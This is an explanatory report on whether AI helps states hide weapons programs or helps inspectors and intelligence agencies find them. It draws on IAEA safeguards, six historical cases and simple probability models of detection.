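# Hiding and Finding State Weapons Programs with AI: Does It Favour Concealment or Detection?

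## How hidden weapons programs are looked for, and what AI could change

Most states have given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban those weapons for all their members. A few governments have signed such treaties and then secretly worked on the weapons, while inspectors, intelligence agencies and, more recently, private researchers tried to detect the programs.

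Artificial intelligence can help both sides. A government might use it to hide a weapons program or make the work look innocent. Those searching for the program might use it to examine far more satellite images, trade records and sensor readings than their analysts could alone. It isn't obvious which use matters more, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other.

### What a program needs that an outsider might notice

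A signature is any observable trace of weapons work, such as heat, particles, seismic waves, purchases, construction or movements of staff. Nuclear programs have the widest range of signatures, and most come from producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Neither occurs naturally in a form that a bomb can use. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the fissile isotope, so a state that uses uranium has to build an enrichment plant to raise that share. A state that uses plutonium needs a reactor to make it inside uranium fuel, and then a chemical plant to separate it out.

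Either way, the state needs years of industrial work. It must obtain and process uranium, buy or make specialised equipment, put up buildings, and recruit people with uncommon training. Reactors give off heat, and plants that handle nuclear material tend to leave minute traces of it on nearby surfaces, so inspectors take samples there.

Final assembly of a weapon is harder to detect, because it involves little material and few people and can be done in a building that looks like any other engineering workshop. Searchers therefore focus mostly on the material, since a state without it cannot have a bomb, however good its design.

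The next conspicuous event after production is a test explosion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the system for detecting tests, which includes an international network of 300 sensor stations that pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles a test makes. But detection counts as timely only if it lets other states act before a usable weapon exists. Detecting a successful test is too late, because the state already has a working device.

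Chemical and biological weapons do not require a single scarce ingredient like fissile material, which takes a large and distinctive plant to produce. Many of the chemicals involved have ordinary industrial uses. Laboratories that study dangerous microbes to make vaccines need much of the same equipment and expertise as laboratories that would turn those microbes into weapons. Outsiders can therefore often see a facility without knowing what it is for.

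### Who looks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated body, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through safeguards, which are inspections, measurements, cameras, seals and analysis. The NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The state first submits a declaration, a formal report of its nuclear material and facilities, which inspectors check against what they find.

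The IAEA likens the core of this work to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a facility's books with what the state has reported, then confirm that the material is there by counting items, weighing them and measuring their radiation. They also check the building against the design the state submitted and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Seals and cameras monitor the site between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

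The IAEA's safeguards department has only about 870 staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly go on site, according to the IAEA Bulletin. The IAEA's workload is rising while its budget stays tight, a recurring complaint in its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The agency is among the bodies now developing AI tools to help.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the inspectorate for chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any weapons they hold and the industrial plants that handle relevant chemicals. The OPCW has verified the destruction of the declared stockpiles, and it routinely inspects declared plants. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

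The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members exchange yearly reports on relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks, which nobody has the authority to check on site, and a small support unit in Geneva handles the paperwork. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A more recent American proposal for an AI system to verify the treaty is meant to fill this gap.

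National intelligence agencies can search without the consent of the state they watch. They use their own state's satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known in arms control as national technical means, and they also run human sources and track suspicious purchases. Inspectors can enter a foreign plant and take samples, which agencies cannot do, but they first need to know where to go, so the two depend on each other. In the nuclear case, Baker describes agencies passing voluntary tips to the IAEA, which combines them with its own limited information and then sends inspectors to the suspect site. Because the tips are voluntary, an agency can hold one back, for instance to protect its source.

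Open-source investigators are the newest group. They work at universities, non-profit institutes and news organisations, and use commercial satellite images, shipping and company records, scientific papers and videos posted online. They have no right of access anywhere and no secret sources, but they can publish what they find, which an intelligence agency often won't do. Their mistakes are public too. A false alarm, meaning a warning about a site or state doing nothing forbidden, can do considerable harm to an innocent government, and it takes up inspectors' time and reduces their credibility.

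### Checking what a state declares, and searching for what it does not

Inspectors have two jobs. They confirm that the material a state has declared is still where it should be, and they establish that the state has no undeclared activity, meaning relevant work or material that it was obliged to declare and did not. Inspectors can work from a list when they check declared material, but to rule out undeclared activity they have a whole country to search and no list.

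For its first two decades under the NPT, the IAEA in practice evaluated each declared facility separately and did not look for undeclared activity elsewhere in the country. Its legal mandate was wider. The states that drafted the standard agreement around 1970 had considered and rejected limiting inspection to material that a state reported. In 1991, inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden program, and over the next two years the agency's board affirmed that the IAEA must verify that declarations are both correct and complete.

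The IAEA's mandate to check that a state's declarations are complete is of limited use without access. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors who want to visit an undeclared location generally have to ask for a special inspection. This is a politically difficult step, and North Korea refused when the IAEA's board backed one in 1993. To address this problem, the board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States can choose whether to adopt the protocol, which gives the IAEA more information about everything connected with a state's nuclear work and wider access to places outside the declared facilities. Baker notes that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the protocol, because the political bar for such a visit is far lower.

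The IAEA publishes its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement, and its wording follows the same division. Where the agency has checked only the declared material, it concludes that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. Where it has also found no sign of undeclared material or work, it concludes that "all nuclear material" did, which officials call the broader conclusion. The statement for 2025 covers 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements in force and 138 had an Additional Protocol as well. These figures and the ones below come from El Balad's Arabic-language news report on the statement, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

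| States in 2025 | Agreements in force | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 63 | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared work still under way |
| 32 | Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
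| 11 | Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for states that have little or no nuclear material | No conclusion |

The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), read to the IAEA's board in June, gives the same figures of 75 and 63 and calls Additional Protocols "indispensable" for any credible assurance about undeclared work.

So the agency could give its fuller assurance, known as the broader conclusion, for 75 of 190 states, about two in five. Lacking it does not make the other 115 suspects. Of these, 63 have accepted the wider access and are waiting for the agency to finish a slow review of the state as a whole, and five are the recognised nuclear powers, for which the question of a hidden weapons programme hardly arises. Progress has still been slow. The IAEA also drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2024, when 61 were under evaluation. Even the broader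 conclusion is only a judgement that inspectors found no sign of hidden work after a serious look, not proof that none exists.

Verifying declared material is easier than finding undeclared plants, but it can also fail if a state withdraws its cooperation. According to the European Union's statement, in 2025 the IAEA could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared. An IAEA report to its board (2026) treats the checks in Iran as overdue. For inspectors, "timely" means re-verifying each type of material at set intervals, which are shorter for the types closest to weapons use. This is narrower than timely detection of a whole program, because an inspectorate could meet every deadline at declared sites and still miss an unreported plant.

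Baker's review of the record up to 2023 supports this. The older IAEA system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programs involved were discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. The stronger system, with Additional Protocols, had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but only a few known attempts at serious violation have tested the stronger system, and the record would not include a program that nobody has found.

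### How programs hide

Dual-use cover means hiding weapons work inside civilian or defensive work that uses the same equipment, materials and people. An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and a laboratory that develops vaccines has good reasons to keep dangerous microbes. The site may be visible, and even declared, so the dispute is about its purpose.

Signature reduction is meant to limit the traces that a satellite, sensor or customs official could detect, which usually makes the program more expensive, slower or smaller. The difficulty for searchers is then noticing anything in the first place.

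A deceptive declaration is a false or incomplete report to the inspectorate. It may omit a site or misdescribe one. Safeguards rely on inspectors comparing the state's own account with the facts, and a deceptive declaration undermines that comparison. It also gives inspectors a way to detect the deception, because a false account has to agree with invoices, staff lists, satellite images and the state's earlier reports.

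A single program can use all of these together, and AI probably won't help equally with each. Language models can fluently write the documents that make up most of a cover story or declaration. They are less useful for hiding physical traces, such as the heat from a reactor. But AI is also good at checking thousands of documents against one another for small contradictions, so even with documents it might end up helping the searchers more.

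### What would count as AI favouring one side

Suppose a state is running a hidden weapons program. Let p0 be the chance of timely detection if neither side uses AI, and p1 the chance if both do. AI favours concealment if p1 is below p0, and detection if p1 is above p0.

Most evidence concerns only one side at a time. Concealment uplift is how much AI lowers the chance of timely detection. Detection uplift is how much AI raises it through the work of inspectors, intelligence agencies or outside investigators. To measure either alone, a researcher would give AI to one side and hold the other still. Call the chance of detection pH when only the hider has AI and pS when only the searchers do. Then the concealment uplift is p0 − pH, the detection uplift is pS − p0, and

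p1 − p0 = detection uplift − concealment uplift + interaction

The last term is whatever changes because the two uses of AI meet each other. It can be large enough to reverse the result.

In an invented example, the chance of timely detection is 60 percent without AI, 80 percent if only the searchers have AI, and 50 percent if only the hider does. The detection uplift is 20 points and the concealment uplift is 10, so if the two simply added, the chance of detection with AI on both sides, p1, would be 70 percent. But if the searchers now rely on software to sort their images and documents, and the hider's AI is good at producing material that misleads it, the interaction might lower p1 by 15 points, to 55 percent. The searchers would then be worse off than before AI, despite having the larger uplift. If the searchers' AI were instead good at recognising AI-made forgeries, the interaction could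 be positive, and p1 would be above 70 percent.

This is why a gain for one side doesn't show which side AI favours overall. A detection model that finds more sites in archived satellite images is evidence about pS and good news for inspectors, but the states that built those sites weren't using AI to hide them from the model. Demonstrations that AI can fake a convincing document usually leave out how a well-equipped inspector would respond.

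The comparison also needs a fixed rate of false alarms, so that it measures whether AI finds more hidden programs without raising more false alarms. An agency could push its chance of detection close to 100 percent by warning about every country, but the warnings would be worthless. False leads matter a great deal because there are only about 275 inspectors to send.

The definition also requires detection to be timely, early enough to leave other governments the months they need to respond before the weapon is finished. AI could lower p1 without hiding anything, by helping a program finish sooner. It could also raise p1 by bringing an existing clue to an analyst's attention a year earlier, even though the clue would have surfaced eventually.

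There is also no reason to expect one answer for all three kinds of weapon. For nuclear programs, p0 depends on large physical plants that inspectors have a legal right to enter. Biological programs show little from outside and nobody has a right to inspect them, so p0 is probably much lower. Those hiding a biological program therefore have less to gain from AI, since detection is already unlikely. Searchers have more room to improve, but far less data to work with.

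## Past programs that were hidden, and what exposed them

Inspectors, defectors and historians have documented six cases of hidden weapons work well enough to compare them. In each case outsiders failed for a time to learn the truth, and the failures were of four kinds. Collection failed when nobody gathered the evidence. Analysis failed when somebody had the evidence but misread it or never put the pieces together. Access failed when inspectors knew which building they wanted to enter but couldn't get in. Political will failed when governments knew enough to act but held back. AI handles information, so it could help much more with some of these failures than others.

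### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and from the early 1980s it ran a secret program to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion. Both men served on the inspection teams that uncovered it.

Iraq's nuclear program used all three routes to concealment for about ten years. Its early work had dual-use cover at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. The inspectors saw only the declared areas, little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the agency's team. Iraq also never reported nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, and it bought equipment abroad through a secret purchasing network.

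Iraq's program came to light only after the country's defeat in early 1991, when the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors much wider rights than the NPT did. In its first declaration, in April, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. In its second, nine days later, it admitted to some. The first inspectors found stripped and bombed buildings at Tuwaitha, where somebody had scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory that Iraq said the site was.

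Within a few weeks other evidence explained what the inspectors had seen. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. A defector claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge enrichment project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program of the 1940s, studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. In late June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back, and chased and photographed them. The British Iraq Inquiry records that Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on 7 July, in a letter that still called the program "peaceful". In September inspectors acting on an intelligence tip found papers on the bomb's design in central Baghdad. That same month The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed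 equipment that inspectors still had not located.

Analysts had missed the program's main enrichment method, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Davis and Kay call this a major error, shared by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Most thought the method was obsolete and did not expect anyone to use it. Even during the war, military planners thought Tarmiya might be a missile plant or a centrifuge plant, which would enrich uranium with fast-spinning machines. They learned how important it was only after a plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at it, and hundreds of people appeared and began removing equipment.

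Inspectors also lacked access. The IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay found no record of any state asking for a special inspection in Iraq. They estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, so it might well have got enough if it hadn't invaded Kuwait.

### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 as it began a huge expansion of its germ weapons work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet program as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

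The Soviet biological weapons program relied on dual-use cover. According to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), several thousand scientists and technicians worked in a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation called Biopreparat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate, so for most of this period the Soviet government did not have to file false declarations to hide the program.

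The cover held for about 17 years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. A second defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Neither man knew everything about the program, because a small directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military side and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions.

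Western governments had one large clue to the Soviet program in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States blamed an accident at a Soviet military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Outside scientists disagreed about which account was right, and none could go there to check. The question stayed open until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

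The failure was therefore mostly in collecting intelligence, since a satellite could photograph an institute but not show what its scientists were working on. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) also fault the treaty for relying on states to report on themselves. The program continued for a time after it was exposed, and the Federation of American Scientists dates it into the 1990s, under the Russian government.

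### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. In its first declaration the next month, it reported separating less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but hid how much more it had made. The concealment was mainly this deceptive declaration, though North Korea had also reduced some signatures by disguising two buildings that looked like nuclear waste stores.

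Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results did not fit the declaration North Korea had made about two months earlier. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the waste, and neither matched the declared history of the fuel. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the analysis pointed to several separation operations. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

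The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of the two suspect buildings. Officials showed the agency's board pictures of the waste area before and after the North Koreans covered it with earth, grass and trees, according to training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory. The images persuaded the board to back a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the agency had relied on information from a third party. It then announced that it would leave the NPT.

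Analysts missed little in this case, and the sampling worked very well. The later failures were a lack of access and then a lack of political will. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that made it almost impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history. It froze the program that October under a deal with the United States, but inspectors would not see the two sites for at least five years. Fischer's history ends with the declaration still unverified and the Security Council reluctant to act. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. More than thirty years after the dispute began, 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that new work at one of the sites could make it harder to establish what had happened there.

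### Iran up to 2002

Iran hid a uranium enrichment program from the IAEA, including a large plant it was building near Natanz. It later acknowledged that its unreported centrifuge work went back to 1985, so the program stayed hidden for about 17 years. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the Natanz site, though where it got its information is still disputed. Inspectors then visited and found Iran in breach of its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

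Until then the inspectors had little to go on, because Iran had not accepted an Additional Protocol and they visited only the places it declared. Under the rules that then applied, a state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. Its failure to report the nuclear material used in its earlier tests was a much clearer violation.

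Collection and access had both failed, and the access problem has come back. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in September that the IAEA had made no progress with Iran.

### The Khan network and Libya

Some of Iran's centrifuge technology came from A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment work. From the late 1980s his network of engineers and middlemen sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The parts came from workshops and trading companies in several countries, and their plausible civilian uses again provided dual-use cover. Libya was also a member of the NPT but declared none of what it bought.

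A. Q. Khan's network operated for about 15 years. It was exposed in October 2003, when a search arranged by American and British officials found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Libya had already opened secret talks with both governments, and in December it gave up its program. Khan confessed on television two months later.

The delay in acting against Khan's network is harder to call a failure of intelligence, because it was mostly a matter of political will, or at least a deliberate choice by people who had much of the evidence. Khan had drawn suspicion as early as the 1970s, when he took enrichment know-how from a Dutch laboratory. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. Governments watched it while deciding when to act. Waiting let them learn more about Khan's customers, but those customers kept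 receiving equipment.

### Syria's reactor

The Syrian program began with talks between Syrian and North Korean officials as early as 1997, according to American intelligence officials quoted by VOA, the US government broadcaster. In 2001 Syria started to build a reactor suited to making plutonium, near the Euphrates in the eastern desert. It did not declare the reactor, and it chose the building's features and location to conceal it. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

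A human source, or at least another government's intelligence, exposed Syria's reactor. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in a speech reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2008) that a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor like one in North Korea. In 2008, American officials showed Congress photographs taken inside the building, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

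American analysts already had some of the evidence. Hayden said that they had noticed the site before the report arrived and would soon have reached the same conclusion without it. According to SpaceWar's summary of the 2008 briefing, they also knew that senior staff from North Korea's nuclear complex had repeatedly visited Syria before construction began, and that in 2002 North Korean officials had been buying equipment for an undisclosed site there. Some of these facts may have looked important only afterwards. Still, construction went on for about six years before anyone outside connected them, which makes this mainly a failure of analysis.

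After the strike, Syria buried the ruins and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to the Israeli bombs. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but it could not settle the matter for more than a decade after that. The situation changed only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

In July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about a site the agency had not known of. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material inside, and confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Most of it was in the form of fuel rods. Before the agency announced its findings, American officials had told reporters that the material was yellowcake, a much less processed form of uranium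 (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

The IAEA also established that Syria had run an undeclared fuel plant. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reported that on 9 September the agency's board ended its 2011 finding of non-compliance. Outsiders found the reactor before it could operate, but the fuel stayed hidden for nineteen years after the strike, until a new government led inspectors to it.

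### What the cases have in common

| Case | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it | Main failure before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 10 years | War, then inspections helped by a defector and imagery | Analysis; also access |
| Soviet biological program | About 17 years after the treaty | Human sources | Collection |
| North Korea's declaration | About 2 months | Physical sampling, then imagery | Little before; access and political will after |
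| Iran | About 17 years | Human sources, through an opposition group | Collection and access |
| Khan network and Libya | About 15 years | Human sources and a searched shipment | Political will |
| Syria's reactor | About 6 years | Human sources, supported by imagery | Analysis; access after |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, a historian who thinks Western agencies could have worked out the truth about Sverdlovsk would move part of the Soviet case from collection to analysis.

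The clearest pattern is that human sources were decisive in four of the six cases, and in Iraq a defector made the inspectors' evidence much easier to interpret. Satellite imagery confirmed suspicions or showed inspectors where to go, but it did not reveal a program by itself in any of the six. Physical sampling exposed the deception only in North Korea. It worked faster than any other method there, but only because the government had let inspectors in and given them the material.

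Trade records did surprisingly little to expose these programs, considering how much Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria had to obtain from abroad. This may have been a failure of analysis more than of collection, since companies and customs offices held many of the relevant records but nobody had combined them. Davis and Kay leave open whether Iraq's purchases should have raised questions, because each item was ordinary and only the quantities were odd. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) credits the Khan and Libyan revelations with prompting governments to combine trade, shipping and network data. It also argues that detection improves in jumps after a crisis, as it did after Iraq. If so, searchers tend to be best prepared for the kind of program they most recently missed.

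Detecting a program did not always stop it. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration at once, but the country still built a bomb. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet program too late, when the country already had its weapons. The programs in Iran, Libya and Syria were detected in time, because none of these countries had a weapon when the world learned of its work. Iraq's program was also discovered before it produced a weapon, but only because Iraq invaded Kuwait.

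Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, although a later model tries to derive a yearly one. The record also omits programs that nobody has found. Nor does the list include cases where analysts believed in a program that didn't exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programs it had already abandoned. Their analysts had underestimated Iraq once and had become too ready to see concealment in ambiguous evidence. A better tool for spotting suspicious patterns doesn't protect against that kind of error and might make it worse.

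AI could plausibly help with analysis in all of these cases, and with some parts of collection, such as reading foreign-language documents or sorting images that nobody had time to open. It would affect access only indirectly, if at all. Stronger evidence can raise the pressure on a state, as when satellite pictures persuaded the IAEA's board to demand an inspection of North Korea in 1993, but North Korea still refused. Political will is even harder for AI to influence. Governments had good information about Khan but delayed acting, and more information might not have made them act sooner.

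### What AI might have changed in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Nobody can rerun these cases, so what follows is conjecture.

If Western agencies had had today's AI in 1988, they could have used it to compare Iraq's orders for parts across several European countries and find that together the orders made little sense for the stated buyers. It could also have flagged the huge electricity supply to a modest factory at Tarmiya. Searching for such mismatches doesn't require a theory about which enrichment method Iraq had chosen, so the AI might have avoided the assumption that misled the experts.

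It might not have worked so neatly. The orders sat in the files of separate companies, and somebody would have had to collect them first. A language model trained on the expert literature of the time, which described the method as obsolete, might have repeated the analysts' mistake with more confidence. Any warning would have gone to an IAEA that didn't accept intelligence and had never carried out a special inspection. Suspicion might have come two or three years earlier, but it is much less clear whether anyone would have acted on it.

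Iraq could also have used AI, but better-written declarations would have done little for it in 1991, since inspectors were by then photographing the equipment on the backs of trucks. The greater worry is that AI could have sped up the program. When the war began, Iraq had only a small part of its planned machinery running. If AI had saved its engineers even two years of trial and error, Iraq might have had material for a bomb before the war, and any analysis afterwards would have found the program too late.

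Exposing the Soviet program depended much more on people. AI might have listed suspicious institutes by comparing their staff and buildings with the papers they published and the medicines they sold. An organisation with thousands of scientists and few products would have stood out. But secret vaccine research and inefficiency would have produced the same pattern at many innocent laboratories, and no inspectorate existed to tell them apart from weapons laboratories.

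Sverdlovsk shows the same limit. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory when they were exposed. The method was simple enough to use in 1979, but scientists outside the country lacked the list of victims, which the Soviet authorities withheld. AI could not have done the analysis without that list.

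On the Soviet side, AI might have helped concealment most by reducing the number of people who knew about the program. A program that needs hundreds of specialists instead of thousands has fewer potential defectors, and its security service can use AI to watch them. How much this would have protected the program is uncertain, because Pasechnik ran an institute and Alibek helped run the whole organisation, and even a much smaller program would have needed people in jobs like theirs.

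## Arguments from theory for each side

All six of those programs predate modern AI, so the historical record can't show which side AI will help. Researchers have instead argued from how concealment and detection work. Both sides have good arguments, but each argument depends on conditions that hold only in some cases.

### Why AI might favour the hider

The simplest argument for concealment is that a state that needs fewer people and buildings has less to hide. Allison and Herzog think AI could have this effect by replacing scarce expertise. Much of what weapons engineers know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and can't easily write it down. States have had to hire or train such people to get that knowledge, but a language model might supply part of it to less experienced staff. Simulation might also replace some of the testing that outsiders could notice.

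AI would do most to shrink design work, which outsiders already had trouble seeing. It would do little to shrink the production of fissile material, which searchers watch most closely, because a plant has to process a certain amount of uranium however good the advice its staff receive. A smaller staff would still mean fewer possible defectors. The argument that AI favours concealment is stronger for biological weapons, which don't need a comparable plant.

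AI could also make cover stories easier to produce and more consistent. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a study of how new technology affects arms control, notes that inspectors learn a lot from gaps and contradictions in a state's reports. A state that used AI to keep its invoices, staff lists and declarations in agreement would leave fewer of them. Vaynman adds that inspectors often take a state's report as their baseline, so a false report could also corrupt detection software trained on it.

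But a state can only make its story consistent with records it controls or knows about, and it doesn't control its foreign suppliers' books or other governments' satellite images. North Korea's first declaration failed because the plutonium did not match the waste, and better paperwork would not have changed that. The state also has to anticipate what inspectors will measure years later, possibly with instruments that don't exist yet.

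A state could also flood analysts with synthetic material. Vaynman cites Todd Myers of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. Myers said in 2019 that American agencies could detect AI-generated images, but that doing so was slow, expensive and required extra images for comparison. Once some fakes are in circulation, analysts have to check many genuine images too. Proving publicly that an image is fake may also reveal what a secret satellite can see.

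This would hurt open-source investigators most, because they depend on material from strangers. An intelligence agency has much less reason to doubt a photograph from its own satellite. Vaynman also points out that a fake exposed within days can still succeed if governments have to decide before then. That matters for a troop movement, but a weapons program takes years, so a few days' confusion should matter only when the program is nearly complete. A sudden flood of images of one valley might also make analysts examine it more closely.

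Finally, a hider who knows how a detector works can prepare for it. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress asked whether the United States could still verify a new missile treaty. Today any government can buy commercial satellite images and see roughly what others see. AI detectors can also be fooled, because small changes to an object can make image-recognition software misidentify it. Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2019 that researchers in the field felt attacks were much easier to design than defences.

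Tricking the searchers' software helps a hider only if the hider knows which software they use and whether the trick has worked. Agencies keep their choice of software secret and have no reason to reveal that they were fooled or that they weren't. Knowing about surveillance can also discourage cheating. Vaynman thinks cheap satellites may persuade some governments that they would certainly be caught.

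### Why AI might favour the finder

A secret program has to stay hidden for years in every channel that could reveal it, such as satellite images, trade records, samples, intercepted messages and defectors. Searchers may need only one leak. But somebody has to recognise the leak for what it is, which analysts failed to do for years in Syria's case, and it has to be convincing enough for other governments to act on it.

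Physical production also leaves traces that software cannot remove. Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, makes this point about 3D printing, which some analysts expect to make enrichment plants easier to hide. A building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and heat probably led analysts to Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea. The same is true of centrifuges designed with an AI's help.

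The argument from physical traces is strongest where the trace is distinctive and somebody is measuring it. It is weaker where civilian work produces the same trace, since the state then only has to explain it. Military planners could see Tarmiya during the 1991 war but misread it. AI can't remove the heat from a building, but it might help a state write a more believable explanation for it.

The third argument for the finder is that AI is good at sifting large amounts of data. Vaynman describes intelligence agencies as having too much information and too few people to look at it, so faster sorting should help. But she notes that AI suits events that happen repeatedly. Software can learn what preparations for a missile test look like because there have been many tests. Secret enrichment plants are harder to learn to recognise because there have been few of them, and each state tried to disguise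 its own.

Searchers can get around this by training software on ordinary activity and having it report anything unusual, though most unusual things are innocent. Montgomery is hopeful about AI but reports that pilot studies have had mixed results. In one, software that read news articles missed known proliferation risks. Software also cannot analyse evidence that searchers never obtain, such as the list of Sverdlovsk's victims.

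### How much one leak is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate the leak argument. Suppose that a program could leak through ten channels, that each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it in time, and that a leak in one does not change the chance of a leak in another. The chance that none of them exposes the program is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, which leaves about a 65 percent chance of exposure.

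If the hider's AI halves each chance to 5 percent, the total falls to 40 percent, so hiding is much easier but far from safe. If AI also lets analysts watch twenty channels instead of ten, the total goes back up to 64 percent. In the terms defined earlier, the concealment uplift is 25 points and the detection uplift is 23 points, so the two nearly cancel. The detection uplift is 23 points because twenty channels at the original 10 percent would give 88 percent.

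Halving the chance of a leak in each channel and doubling the number of channels roughly cancel because, when each chance is small, the total chance of exposure depends mainly on the sum of the chances. Ten channels at 10 percent and twenty at 5 percent have the same sum. A searcher who faces a hider with half the leaks therefore needs about twice as many channels, and the added ones must be new and of the same quality. Speed has a similar effect to secrecy. If AI let a program finish in half the time, each channel would have half as long to leak, and the chance of exposure with ten channels at 10 percent would fall to about 40 percent without the state hiding anything better.

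The hider's AI probably won't affect all channels equally. Suppose five of the ten are paper channels, such as invoices and declarations, and five are physical, such as heat and particles. Even if AI eliminated all evidence from the paper channels, the physical ones would still give a 41 percent chance of exposure.

All of this assumes that channels leak independently, which is unrealistic. A careless security service tends to be careless everywhere, while a good one closes many channels at once. Suppose that half of all programs are careful, with a 2 percent chance of a leak in each channel, and half are careless, with an 18 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance of exposure falls from 65 to 52 percent, because the careless programs often leak through more than one channel while the careful ones usually escape.

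| Assumption | Ten channels, no AI | Ten channels, AI halves each chance | Twenty channels, AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels are independent and one leak is enough | 65% | 40% | 64% |
| Half the programs are careful and half careless | 52% | 35% | 52% |
| Channels are independent but searchers need two leaks | 26% | 9% | 26% |

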